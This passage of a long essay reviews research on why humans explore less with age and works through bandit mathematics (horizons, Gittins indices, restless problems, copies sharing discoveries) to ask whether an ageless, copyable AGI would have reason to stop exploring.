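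P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + α)/σ))

where D is how many points better the less familiar machine has done so far, α is a bonus, in points, for the information it offers, and σ is the randomness of the choice. Suppose the less familiar machine has averaged 8 points less, so that D is −8, and σ is 8. A player with no information bonus chooses that machine about 27% of the time. With a bonus of 8 points, the player finds the two machines equally attractive and chooses each half the time.

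More randomness would also bring the figure closer to 50%. To measure randomness separately, the researchers included games in which the player had seen two payouts from each machine. Neither machine then offers more information than the other, so a player who picks the one with the lower average more often is choosing more randomly. If players do this more when the horizon is longer, psychologists call the increase random exploration, while the information bonus produces directed exploration.

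The bonus and the randomness both increased when students had six choices ahead of them instead of one, the bonus in 25 of the 30 people in the analysis and the randomness in 28. With six choices, students picked the less familiar machine half the time when it had averaged 8 points less. The best possible strategy has a bonus of zero with one choice left and about 3 points with six, and no randomness in either case. The students were therefore right to value information more when they had more choices left, but they valued it more than it was worth in points.

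Later studies mostly agree. Xu, Harms and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration*, found a modest increase in directed exploration with a longer horizon in two groups of children aged 10 to 13. Older adults show a clear increase. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* is the partial exception. Its 82 participants explored more randomly with a longer horizon, but the increase in their directed exploration was small enough to be due to chance.

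Students alternated between long and short games, so their age, knowledge and brains were the same in both. The number of choices left can therefore change how much someone explores without any change in an innate drive, and exploration recovers as soon as a long game begins.

Even so, a shorter remaining life cannot directly explain why older people explore less in these games. A 70-year-old playing the horizon task has the same six choices as a student, and every player in the grid game of Giron and colleagues had 25, whether they were 5 or 55. Older adults respond to the horizon too, but their information bonus is lower to begin with, and the number of choices cannot explain that. The lower bonus might come from a habit that older people bring from lives in which time really is short, from an innate schedule, or from some other cause.

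### Perceived time left in life

Older people do seem to respond to how much life they have left when they choose their company. According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people who see a long future ahead like to explore and meet new people, while those who feel that time is short prefer what is emotionally meaningful now. In this theory, age matters mainly because older people usually have less time left.

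Carstensen and her colleagues often test this by asking people to imagine a free half hour and pick someone to spend it with: a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance who they seem to have a lot in common with, or the author of a book they have read. Older people usually choose the relative more often than young people do. But young people choose much as older people do when they imagine that they are about to move to another part of the country. Older people choose like the young when they imagine a call from their doctor about a medical advance that will greatly lengthen their lives.

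In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) treated the pandemic as a natural version of these experiments. They asked 831 American adults the question in spring 2020, when people of every age had reason to think about death, and another 1,017 in 2021, once vaccines were available.

| Survey | Chose the relative, 18–35 | 36–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
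| April 2020 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age differences were small enough to be due to chance in 2020, but not in 2021. Most of the change came from the young, as the theory predicts. In June 2021 the difference was also clear among people who were fully vaccinated, but not among the 142 who weren't.

These figures have other possible explanations. The researchers did not ask participants how much time they thought they had left, so the shorter horizon is an inference from the date. Lockdowns may have made young people miss their families, especially as the question specified a relative they had not seen recently. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was not much smaller in April 2020 (11 points) than in March 2021 (15 points), and the later survey had twice as many participants, which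 made a gap easier to detect.

The evidence is weaker for another part of the theory, that older people tend to feel better than younger ones because of the shift towards emotional goals. If this is right, anyone who sees their future as limited should feel better too. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge several studies in which such people felt no better, and some in which they felt worse. Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *TIME HORIZONS VERSUS TIME SAVORING*, responded with a new questionnaire about how much people value time as it becomes scarce. In a sample of 1,384 adults, scores rose modestly with age, and people with higher scores tended to be happier. These problems concern well-being and don't affect the experiments on choosing company, but they cast some doubt on how well the older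 questionnaire measures people's sense that time is running out.

A shorter future doesn't always make people want less information, either. In *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, Shavit and Carstensen (2020) asked 262 people aged 18 to 93 to choose among four activities and let them look up facts about each one first. Older participants preferred more information, particularly about how emotionally meaningful the activities would be. The researchers had reasoned that people value time more as it runs out, so they should take more care in deciding how to spend it. That would be instrumental curiosity, which can grow as people have less time left.

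### Protection and responsibility

Children can explore partly because other people bear the consequences of their mistakes. Gopnik notes that children contribute very little to their own support until about age five, and that between five and seven they start school or, in many societies, begin taking part in adult work. The steep fall in exploration that Giron and colleagues measured overlaps with those years, but so much else changes at that age that the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

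If protection encourages exploration, children who have less of it should explore less than others of the same age. Xu and colleagues tested this with the horizon task, in 78 children and then in another 84. The children also answered questions about how predictable their lives were, such as whether they could count on food, money and their parents' supervision. In both groups, those who reported less predictable lives chose the less familiar machine less often, especially when they had six choices and the information would have been most useful. They tended to stick with the machine they knew even when the other had paid more, so they did not seem to be chasing quick rewards.

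The result is a correlation, although it remained when the researchers controlled for anxiety in one group and stress in the other. Parents' reports of stressful events in the family did not predict how much a child explored. And in a second game, where children decided when to leave one apple tree for a fresh one, an unpredictable life made no detectable difference. The young rats approached a signal for a shock most readily when their mother was present, which is further evidence that safety encourages exploration. But none of these studies followed people as they became providers, so we learn more from them about insecure children than about why secure ones explore less when they grow up.

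### Dopamine and the ageing brain

As the body ages, the brain's reward system may fade, which would be the nearest human equivalent of a falling β(t). Much of the research concerns dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other and that is involved in both pursuing rewards and learning from them. Dopamine signalling weakens with age, which could mean that older people are less attracted to new things or that they learn less from what they find. In the earlier example of the two doors, a weaker drive would stop a person from opening door B, while weaker learning would make someone who had already opened it slower to realize that it was better.

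Phelps and colleagues did not measure dopamine, but their analysis of response times is relevant to the difference. In their model, a person choosing between two machines accumulates evidence until the total reaches a threshold, then decides. The evidence consists of a signal, which pushes towards the option the person values more, and random noise. For older adults, the signal from information was weaker relative to the noise, so a machine being less familiar had less influence on their choices.

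Either a weaker drive or an unchanged drive in a noisier brain would produce this result, and the model can't be used to distinguish them because it estimates only the ratio of signal to noise. The researchers discuss how a brain could become noisier with less dopamine and noradrenaline, a related chemical. Groups of brain cells may then respond less selectively, which would blur all sorts of information. In games with one free choice, the older adults' signal from the points themselves was also weaker, which looks more like a general loss of clarity than a loss of interest in the unfamiliar.

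Noise alone should make people's choices more random, but the older adults' caution counteracted this effect. When the researchers gave the model of an older adult a younger adult's lower threshold, its choices became 18.5% more random in games with one free choice and 29.4% more random in games with six. The caution may be a sensible way to cope with a noisier brain.

The averages also hide a minority of older adults who behaved very differently. In *Differential Impacts of Healthy Cognitive Aging on Directed and Random Exploration*, Mizell, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 51 older adults with 32 younger ones. Phelps and colleagues later included these data in their larger sample. About 26% of the older adults sought almost no information, and avoided the more informative machine even when it was clearly the better choice. They did worse at the game, while the other older adults did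 about as well as the young. An innate schedule common to all humans would more likely produce a gradual decline in most people than a near-total one in a quarter of them.

The horizon task is a poor test of weaker learning, because in the original version the earlier payouts stay on the screen and players have little to remember. Gopnik cites a more informative experiment, in which the brains of older monkeys adapted to a pattern of sounds or touches only when the pattern mattered for their goals, while young monkeys' brains adapted to it either way. This resembles the change Byrnes expects in an AGI, from learning for its own sake to learning for a purpose. But the experiment measured plasticity, and older monkeys may find useless patterns just as interesting even though their brains no longer adapt to them.

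Spreng and Turner suggest how dopamine could reduce exploration in old age even if novelty keeps its appeal. Knowledge and cheerful expectations may make familiar options more rewarding, which would strengthen the dopamine signals favouring them. Those signals influence the brain's main source of noradrenaline, a small cluster of cells that fires in short bursts when an animal concentrates on a known goal and more steadily when it explores. Damage to this cluster with age would then make it harder to switch back to exploring. Spreng and Turner assembled this account from separate findings, and they do not specifically predict how the circuit's motivational part changes with age.

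In younger people, the chemistry seems to relate more to how randomly they choose. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports that a simple kind of random exploration, which ignores how good the options are, changes between childhood and adolescence. It links this kind of exploration to noradrenaline. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* suggests that an overactive dopamine system may drive adolescents to seek novelty, but the research it cites connects dopamine with more random choices, not with the rate of learning. Nussenbaum and colleagues measured the preference for novelty directly and found it no stronger in adolescents than in adults.

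### Two declines with different causes

People may explore less as they grow up for a different reason than they do as they grow old. During childhood, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, gains control over other areas, and Gopnik thinks that this narrows exploration. She cites evidence that interfering with the prefrontal cortex makes people give a wider range of answers in tests of creative thinking. But prefrontal control weakens in old age, so if it always limited exploration, older people should start to explore more.

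They seem to do the opposite. *Prefrontal Brain Microstructural Integrity is Related to an Exploitation Bias* reports that, among 109 older adults who had brain scans, those with poorer tissue in several prefrontal areas relied more on exploitation. The frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was the best predictor. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, researchers magnetically stimulated the right side of this area during the horizon task, which affected directed but not random exploration. Spreng and Turner add that young adults also explore less when a task gives them more to keep in mind. Older people may therefore do less directed exploration because they have less mental capacity to spare.

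A mature prefrontal cortex may therefore suppress haphazard exploration while making deliberate exploration possible. If so, its development in childhood and its decline in old age could both reduce exploration. This doesn't explain everything, since the young children in the grid game chose more erratically but also gave uncertainty more weight. But if it is even partly right, a single curve for β(t) that falls from infancy to old age would combine two largely unrelated changes.

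### Which causes would an AGI share?

Researchers have not established that any part of the human decline comes from an innate drive that weakens with age. Nussenbaum and colleagues write that the cause of the shift in childhood remains unclear, and Spreng and Turner list the relative importance of knowledge, mental control and motivation in later life among the open questions. If people do have a drive that weakens on a schedule, natural selection presumably favoured that schedule because of the conditions of human life, and programmers would still have to ask which of those conditions apply to an AGI.

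Growing knowledge does apply to an AGI, and it reduces the curiosity reward without any change in β(t), but only in subjects the system has learned about. An AGI that knows chemistry thoroughly still has much to discover when somebody gives it a problem in contract law. If its programmers had set β(t) to zero because of its success in chemistry, they would be relying on the system to work out for itself that exploring law was worthwhile.

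An AGI would be short of time only if programmers made it so, for example by setting a deadline or by making rewards count for less the later they arrive. They would not need to change the curiosity weight as well. The students in the horizon task explored less whenever a game left them a single choice, though their innate drives had not changed.

An AGI would not age as a brain does. Its hardware can fail, but a new machine can run the same program with everything it has learned. Programmers could imitate ageing by adding noise to the system's decisions or limiting its capacity to plan, but it is hard to see why they would. Much of what looks like wisdom in the older players, such as waiting for more evidence, may compensate for a problem that the machine doesn't have.

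The move from protected child to provider has a closer parallel, though again only if people arrange it. A system might learn to run a power grid in a simulation, where a blackout harms nobody, and then take over a real one. It should experiment much less on the real grid, because mistakes there can do real harm. Programmers can account for that harm directly by penalizing blackouts in the task reward. The system would then have a reason to be careful on the real grid and to keep experimenting in the simulation, whereas a lower β(t) would reduce its curiosity in both.

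## Would a mind that does not age or die have a reason to stop exploring?

Students in the horizon task explored less when they had fewer choices left in a game. People also have fewer choices left as they age, but a machine might not. Mathematics can partly tell us how much this matters, because in simple problems we can calculate exactly how much a learner should explore. The learner in these problems has only instrumental curiosity, with no curiosity drive.

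### When an unknown lever is worth a try

Besides the two restaurants, Gopnik gives the example of two levers, one familiar and one unknown. Suppose each lever gives either one point or nothing. The player knows the familiar lever's probability of giving a point, λ, but considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the unknown lever. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior.

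A player who starts from a uniform prior and then sees s wins and f losses should put the chance of a win on the next pull at (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This chance is 1/2 before any pulls, 2/3 after one win, 1/3 after one loss and 3/4 after two wins.

With one pull left, the player can't use anything the pull reveals. The unknown lever is worth 0.5 points on average, so the player should try it only if λ is below 0.5.

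With two pulls left, the first can inform the second. A player who tries the unknown lever expects 1/2 a point from it. If it wins, the player stays and expects another 2/3. If it loses, the player goes back to the familiar lever and expects λ. As long as λ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the total is

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × λ = 5/6 + λ/2

Two pulls of the familiar lever are worth 2λ. The two plans are equally good when λ = 5/9, or about 0.556, so if the familiar lever pays 55% of the time, the player should try the unknown one first, even though its estimated chance of paying is only 50%.

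With three pulls left, a player whose first pull wins should stay for the second, which is worth 2/3. If that wins too, which has a probability of 2/3, the third pull is worth 3/4. If it loses, the estimate is back at 1/2 and the player switches to the familiar lever. A player whose first pull loses takes the familiar lever twice. Altogether the plan is worth

1/2 + 1/2 × (2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × λ) + 1/2 × 2λ = 13/12 + 7λ/6

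This equals 3λ, the value of three familiar pulls, when λ = 13/22, or about 0.591.

The threshold keeps rising as the number of pulls grows. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, calculated it for doctors who must choose a treatment for one patient after another. The threshold for an untried treatment is 0.811 with 40 patients left and 0.856 with 80.

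Their figures also show that a shorter future can reverse a decision. Suppose one treatment has worked for 1 patient out of 3 and another for 5 out of 10. With a uniform prior for each, the estimated success rates are 40% and 50%. With 80 patients left to treat, the rule that Villar and colleagues describe gives the next patient the treatment with the worse record, because doctors know less about it and many patients could benefit if it turns out to be good. With 40 left, the rule narrowly favours the treatment with the better record.

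### The Gittins index

An endless series of pulls needs a different calculation, because there is no last pull to work back from and the total reward may be infinite. The usual solution is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step until it arrives. At a γ of 0.9, a point ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point today. A lever that paid one point at every step forever would be worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points at a γ of 0.9 and 100 points at 0.99.

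A lever's Gittins index is the same threshold as before, but for a game with no last pull. It is the value of λ at which a player who discounts future rewards would be indifferent between the unknown lever and a familiar one that pays with probability λ. The index is named after the statistician John Gittins, who proved with D. M. Jones in 1974 that a player with any number of unknown levers gets the best possible result on average by calculating each lever's index separately and always pulling the one with the highest. Without this theorem, the player would have to consider every combination of what they might learn about all the levers.

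The theorem requires that the player pull one lever at a time, that the other levers stay exactly as they were, that the future be endless, and that the discount factor be constant. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that the theorem fails in general under other kinds of discounting. In small tests with two levers, however, the index strategy behaved almost exactly like the best one.

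There is no simple formula for the index of a win-or-lose lever, because a player can reach infinitely many different records of wins and losses. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, describes a way to approximate it as closely as anyone likes. The method starts with a guess for λ and calculates how much better off the player would be with the unknown lever available:

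V(s, f) = max{ p − λ + γ[p · V(s + 1, f) + (1 − p) · V(s, f + 1)], 0 }

Here p is the estimated chance of a win after s wins and f losses. The first option is pulling the unknown lever, which gains p − λ on this pull and leads to a new record. The second is pulling the familiar lever, which gains nothing extra. A computer starts from records far in the future, where discounting makes any error tiny, and works back to the untried lever. If V is positive there, the guess for λ was too low, so the computer raises it and repeats the calculation.

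For an untried lever with a uniform prior, this recursion gives an index of about 0.703 when γ is 0.9. Villar and colleagues' published table gives 0.870 when γ is 0.99. *Gittens Index* (2019), a short web article, reproduces some of Gittins's 1979 figures, including 0.621 when γ is 0.75.

| The player's future | Untried lever is worth a pull if the familiar one pays less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 pull left | 50.0% |
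| 2 pulls left | 55.6% |
| 3 pulls left | 59.1% |
| 40 pulls left | 81.1% |
| 80 pulls left | 85.6% |
| Endless, γ = 0.75 | 62.1% |
| Endless, γ = 0.9 | 70.3% |
| Endless, γ = 0.99 | 87.0% |

When γ is 0.99, the player behaves as if an untried lever were worth 0.87 points a pull, although it yields only 0.5 on average. The extra 0.37 is an exploration bonus that comes entirely from the task reward, since β is zero throughout.

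### Not ageing and not dying

A drinking glass in a busy café doesn't wear out, but somebody may drop it on any day. A glass that has survived for ten years is as likely to survive tomorrow as a new one. It does not age in the sense that matters here, because its risk of being destroyed does not rise with time.

Suppose an agent has the same risk of destruction, h, at every step, whatever it does. Its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps from now is (1 − h)^t, so a future reward of one point is worth (1 − h)^t points on average. A discount factor of 1 − h would give the reward the same value. An agent with a 1% risk at each step should therefore explore like an immortal one with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. If its programmers also discount future rewards, the two factors multiply.

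This agent can die, but however long it has existed, it can expect about 100 more steps on average. Edwards notes that if the discount factor is constant, a lever's index does not depend on the time. After a million steps, an untried lever still has an index of 0.870, and the agent should be as willing to try it as it was at its first step, if its best alternative is no better than it was then.

A rising risk of death produces the decline in exploration that people expect from age. Suppose the risk climbs from 1% to 10% per step and then stays there. By the end, an untried lever is worth pulling only if the familiar one gives a reward less than 70.3% of the time. The threshold is higher at the beginning, but still below the 87% it would be if the risk stayed at 1%, because a young agent has to allow for the higher risk later. So if people explore less because they have less time left, it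 is because their risk of death rises with age. Someone who could die in an accident but whose yearly risk never rose would have no such reason to explore less at 70 than at 20.

Removing death as well lengthens the horizon. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, cite a proof that a lever's index never falls as the discount factor rises, which means as the player becomes more patient. For very patient players, the index comes close to the highest average payout the lever could plausibly have, as *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows for levers with bell-shaped payouts. Such a player treats every lever as possibly the best until the evidence rules that out.

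When γ is exactly 1, an immortal agent doesn't discount future rewards at all, and *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* notes that nobody can obtain the index in that case. A lever that gives a reward 60% of the time and one that gives a reward 90% of the time both bring infinite total rewards, so the totals give no reason to prefer either. Programmers could tell the agent to maximize its average reward per step instead. It would then have a reason to explore eventually, but it would lose nothing by putting that off for a million steps, or for another million after that.

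Programmers usually give a reinforcement learner a discount factor (γ) below 1, whether or not anything threatens it. A machine that will run forever with a γ of 0.9 explores no more than a mortal one with a 10% risk of destruction at every step. Immortality lengthens the horizon only if the system places some value on the distant future.

### Knowing enough to stop

Gopnik's other reason for exploring early applies even to an agent whose horizon never shrinks. We can check this directly with the published table because γ stays at 0.99 throughout. Suppose a player has seen equal numbers of wins and losses on a lever, so the estimated chance of a win remains 50%. The exploration bonus is the index minus this estimate.

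| Wins and losses seen | Index | Exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.870 | 0.370 |
| 1 of each | 0.784 | 0.284 |
| 2 of each | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 3 of each | 0.695 | 0.195 |
| 5 of each | 0.650 | 0.150 |

The bonus more than halves after ten pulls, although the player is no closer to death and no less patient. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) extends the result to many other kinds of lever, showing that when two levers have the same estimated payout, the player gains more from having the one with less evidence behind it.

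A player can also stop exploring too soon. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild modeled how shops learn what price to charge and showed that a learner who follows the best possible strategy may settle permanently on the worse option. Chakravorty and Mahajan report that later work found the same for the Gittins index. The strategy eventually pulls one lever forever, and there is always some chance that another was better.

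The published indices show how this can happen. Suppose the familiar lever pays 72% of the time, the untried one really pays 90% of the time, and γ is 0.99. The untried lever has an index of 0.870, so the player tries it. One time in ten, the first pull loses. The index then falls to 0.7005, just below 0.72, and the player returns to the familiar lever. Pulling that lever teaches the player nothing about the other, so the comparison never changes. At least one player in ten will therefore abandon the better lever forever.

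None of these players has made a mistake. Under a uniform prior, the unknown lever has only about an 8% chance of being better than the familiar one after one loss, and a player who kept pulling it to find out would probably lose more than they gained. A more patient player would give the lever more chances, but for any discount factor below 1 some risk of stopping on the worse lever remains. An optimal learner tries to earn as much as possible on average, and it would usually earn less if it insisted on learning the truth about every lever.

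A mind that did not age or die could therefore have good reason to stop exploring a particular set of options. But what it had learned about those options would reduce its interest in a new one only if one of them was so good that the new one was unlikely to beat it. Whether it stopped exploring altogether would depend on how often it met new options and whether the old ones stayed the same.

### Worlds that keep changing

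Mathematicians call a problem restless if its levers can change while nobody is pulling them, so that what a player knows about them goes out of date. Suppose that at every step there is a 1% chance that the unknown lever's probability of paying changes to a new value, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A player who has seen the lever lose once puts its chance of paying at 33%. After 69 steps without trying it, the chance that it has changed is about half, so the estimate is back up to 42%. After 230 steps the estimate is 48%, and the player knows almost as little as at the start. If the lever was worth trying at the start, it will eventually be worth trying again after each loss, so the player should never stop exploring for good.

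The jumping game of Blanco and colleagues was a restless problem too. Working out exactly how often to go back is much harder in such problems than in a stable world. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless problems in 1988. Villar and colleagues explain that the index doesn't exist for every such problem and doesn't guarantee the best result, although it usually comes close.

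Too much change can make exploring less worthwhile. If the lever's probability changed at every step, the result of one pull would not help predict the next. According to *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, one condition for curiosity to be useful is that the world is unpredictable enough that there is something to learn, but not so unpredictable that the learning is worthless.

Even a changing world does not always justify exploring forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One gives half a point at every step. The other gives nothing until some unknown moment, and one point at every step from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that this moment will never come, considers early moments more likely than late ones, and has a discount factor of 0.9.

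At the first step, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives a reward. Trying it once and then acting on the result has an average value of 0.5875 per step, with later steps discounted, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt at any later time is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up for good, even though the action may still start to give a reward one day.

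The two examples differ in how likely further change remains. A lever with a 1% chance of changing at each step is as likely to have improved in the last 100 steps at the end of a long life as at the beginning. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, the world can change only once, and each failure makes it less likely that the change will ever come. An agent that does not age should keep exploring the first kind of world but may reasonably stop exploring the second.

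### A guarantee that requires endless exploration

Cohen and colleagues also examined what would happen if designers refused to accept the risk of stopping exploration too soon and required agents to be asymptotically optimal. In its strong form, asymptotic optimality guarantees that an agent's prospects will eventually come arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its current situation. This guarantee holds in every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including worlds that change and worlds with inescapable traps.

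Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it works in a factory with a red button, has pressed the button five times without any benefit, and will never press it again. Another possible world is identical except that the sixth press brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it would behave the same way in both and miss the reward in the second. The guarantee covers the second world too, so an agent that meets it cannot give up on the button. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

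Some of these sequences will be dangerous. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and the chance of surviving endless attempts is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. For an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean a great loss of freedom. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital that won't let patients have pens.

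An agent can meet the guarantee and still explore less and less. Cohen and colleagues describe three designs that do so. In two of them, the agent explores only when it expects to learn enough from exploring. Because the amount it can learn is limited, it waits longer and longer between experiments, but it never stops experimenting for good. The guarantee also holds if the agent is destroyed, because an agent in a trap where every reward is zero is doing as well as any agent could from that position.

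Several conditions limit what the proof implies for an AGI. Cohen and colleagues make a No Heaven assumption, which says the agent never reaches a state where it gets close to the highest possible reward forever, since it could safely stop exploring there. They add that all existing designs with the guarantee get destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption. The agent must also have an unlimited future in a single world that never restarts, which is not how most reinforcement learning systems train. The result holds only as time goes to infinity and gives no estimate of when the agent will be destroyed, so a system that runs for ten years might never come to harm.

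The proof's most important condition is the guarantee that the agent will do well even in a world where the sixth press of a button leads to paradise. An agent that maximizes its average discounted reward, and considers such worlds extremely unlikely, can leave the button alone, as the agent in the two-action example does. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

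The theorem shows that no designer can guarantee both that an agent will eventually do as well as possible in every conceivable world and that it will stay out of traps. This doesn't mean that long-lived agents have to be reckless, but a designer who wants safety has to weaken the first guarantee and accept that the agent may stop exploring while better options remain.

Traps also complicate the comparison between death and discounting, which assumed that the risk of destruction was the same whatever the agent did. When exploring is itself dangerous, a longer future increases both the value of a discovery and the loss from being destroyed. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 points per step and must give up one step's earnings to try an experiment. The experiment has a 5% chance of revealing a way to earn 0.8 instead, and a 1% chance of destroying the agent. If the agent otherwise expects 10 more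 steps, it would gain about 0.1 points on average from the possible discovery, but lose 0.06 from the risk of destruction and 0.6 from the lost step, so it should not try. With 1,000 steps ahead, the gain is 10 points and the losses are about 6 and 0.6, so the experiment is worthwhile. But if the risk of destruction were 2%, the loss would be about 12 points, and the agent should refuse however long its future. A very long horizon therefore makes the time spent exploring almost irrelevant but makes an irreversible mistake far more damaging.

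Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, called Mentee, that avoids the problem by leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Mentee sometimes hands over control and observes what happens, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible traps, it outperformed both its mentor and existing agents with the stronger guarantee. The proof assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers, and the approach is only as safe as the mentor. Mentee is also an idealized design that would have to consider every computable world, so the proof is best read as evidence that exploration can wind down safely in principle.

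### Would an AGI's future be open-ended?

An AGI could have a very long future and still work on tasks with deadlines. If it has a week to improve a solar cell, it should test unusual materials in the first few days and spend the last few refining the best result. Its willingness to explore would fall during the week and recover when the next task began. Some kinds of information would also stay useful longer than others. On the last afternoon, learning another fact about one coating might be worthless, but finding a better way to use the laboratory's software could still help with the next hundred tasks.

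Training often imposes a shorter limit, because programmers commonly divide it into episodes, such as single games of chess, and reset the world after each. A system that cares only about reward within the episode has less and less reason to explore as the end approaches, like the player with one pull left. But the training process continues after the episode and can use what the system found on its last move to improve how it plays the next game, even though the system itself has no reason to want that information. According to *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, a system with no long-term rewards within an episode will also not care about preserving itself, because it has nothing to survive for.

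AI companies withdraw old models when they have better ones. A model with a fixed retirement date has less time left each day. If a company might instead replace it at any time, with the same 5% chance every month, it can expect another 20 months however long it has been in service. More realistically, the chance of replacement rises as newer models overtake it. The model's expected remaining time would then shrink, which is the part of aging that matters for exploration, even though nothing in it has worn out.

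Retirement shortens the horizon only for a system whose rewards depend on how long it remains in service. If its reward covers only the current task, retiring in two years doesn't change what it should explore today. If it is rewarded for what its successors achieve with its discoveries, the horizon extends past its retirement. And if it can share its discoveries with copies of itself, even a brief investigation may be useful many times over.

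Whoever runs the system may therefore have a longer horizon than the system does. A company that plans to build a successor wants to know what else the old model could discover, but a model that earns rewards only until its last day has less reason to explore as that day approaches. The programmers would have to reward the model for finding that information. They might then need a larger β(t) at the end of the model's service than in the middle, the reverse of what the analogy with human life suggests.

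## What changes when a learner can be copied?

A company can run thousands of copies of one trained system and share what any one of them learns with all the others. Animals can't do this, and most of what a cat knows about hunting dies with the cat. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that this difference removes much of the reason for childhood and for curiosity. If so, human life would be a poor model even for a machine with as little time left as a person.

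### One childhood for every copy

Gwern's example is a kitten that trips over its own paws while pouncing. An adult cat that clumsy would starve, so cats have to learn while they are young. Every kitten starts from almost nothing, because nobody can put an adult cat's brain into a kitten's skull and the genome can't store everything the adult has learned. But a robot cat's skills lie in its weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns, and a programmer can copy them into a new body. No two bodies are quite alike, but Gwern expects a network trained on many varied simulations to adapt within seconds or minutes, whereas a newborn kitten needs at least half a year.

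If a kitten takes half a year to learn to be a cat, a thousand kittens spend 500 years learning in total, while a thousand robot cats need only half a year because one can learn and the rest can be copies of it. But the first system of its kind has no weights to copy, so it still faces the bootstrapping problem that Byrnes wants a curiosity drive to solve. Gwern suggests that it could learn from simulations or from the vast amount of video people have made of themselves, including their foolish stunts. People may already have done much of the exploring, but their records will be less useful for a solar cell made of a material that nobody has tested.

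Copies also share the original's gaps. A thousand copies of the earlier system that underestimated door B would all stay with door A. Kittens differ in temperament and experience, so a few in a thousand would probably try B.

### Repaying the cost of a trial

A small calculation shows how far Gwern is right that systems which pool their experience have no individual lifetimes within which learning must pay for itself. Suppose that trying a new method costs 20 points and has a 1% chance of revealing an improvement worth 1 point per step for the next 50 steps. If n copies can use the improvement, the expected gain is

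0.01 × 1 × 50 × n

| Who tries the method | Expected gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 0.5 | 20 | −19.5 |
| One of 100 copies that share the find | 50 | 20 | +30 |
| All 100 copies, each repeating the same trial | 50 | 2,000 | −1,950 |

A single agent should not try the method. With more than 40 copies the trial is worthwhile, but only one copy needs to run it. If there are 100 copies, the other 99 can benefit from the result without being curious at all.

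The discovery still has to make up for what was lost in finding it, but the gains can now come from all the copies instead of from one copy's lifetime. The total gain also depends on how long the discovery stays useful. If the improvement went out of date after 10 steps, 100 copies would gain only 10 points on average, and the trial would again not be worthwhile.

Many more copies should explore when there are many things to try. Suppose each of the 100 copies has a different untested method, each method has an independent 1% chance of revealing the same improvement, and all the copies must decide at once. The first trial adds 50 points on average. Each further trial adds slightly less, because another copy may succeed anyway, but even the 92nd adds just over 20. The fleet therefore does best if 92 copies explore, although none of them would have explored alone. Copying can make it worthwhile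 to explore many more questions, even though it can make most exploration of any single question unnecessary.

Copying also changes which risks are worth taking. The single agent in an earlier example should have refused an experiment that would gain it 10 points on average, because the risk of destruction would lose it about 12. If 100 copies could use the discovery, the average gain would be 1,000 points, but the average loss would still be about 12 because only one copy would be at risk. A fleet that values only its own points should therefore be far more willing to risk one of its members. This is a problem if the experiment could also destroy something outside the fleet, because the fleet would not count that loss.

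### Free riders

Animals sometimes divide exploration among individuals too. Gopnik gives the example of honeybees, whose scouts explore while other bees exploit what is already known. She suggests that shamans and scientists may be the explorers in human societies. Such arrangements encourage free riding, a problem that, on her account, human childhood avoids.

Copies with identical weights can still free-ride, depending on their rewards. If each copy earns points only for its own work, a copy that makes the trial loses 20 points and gains 0.5. Each copy scores higher by waiting for another to make the trial, so none does, and the fleet misses an average gain of 30 points.

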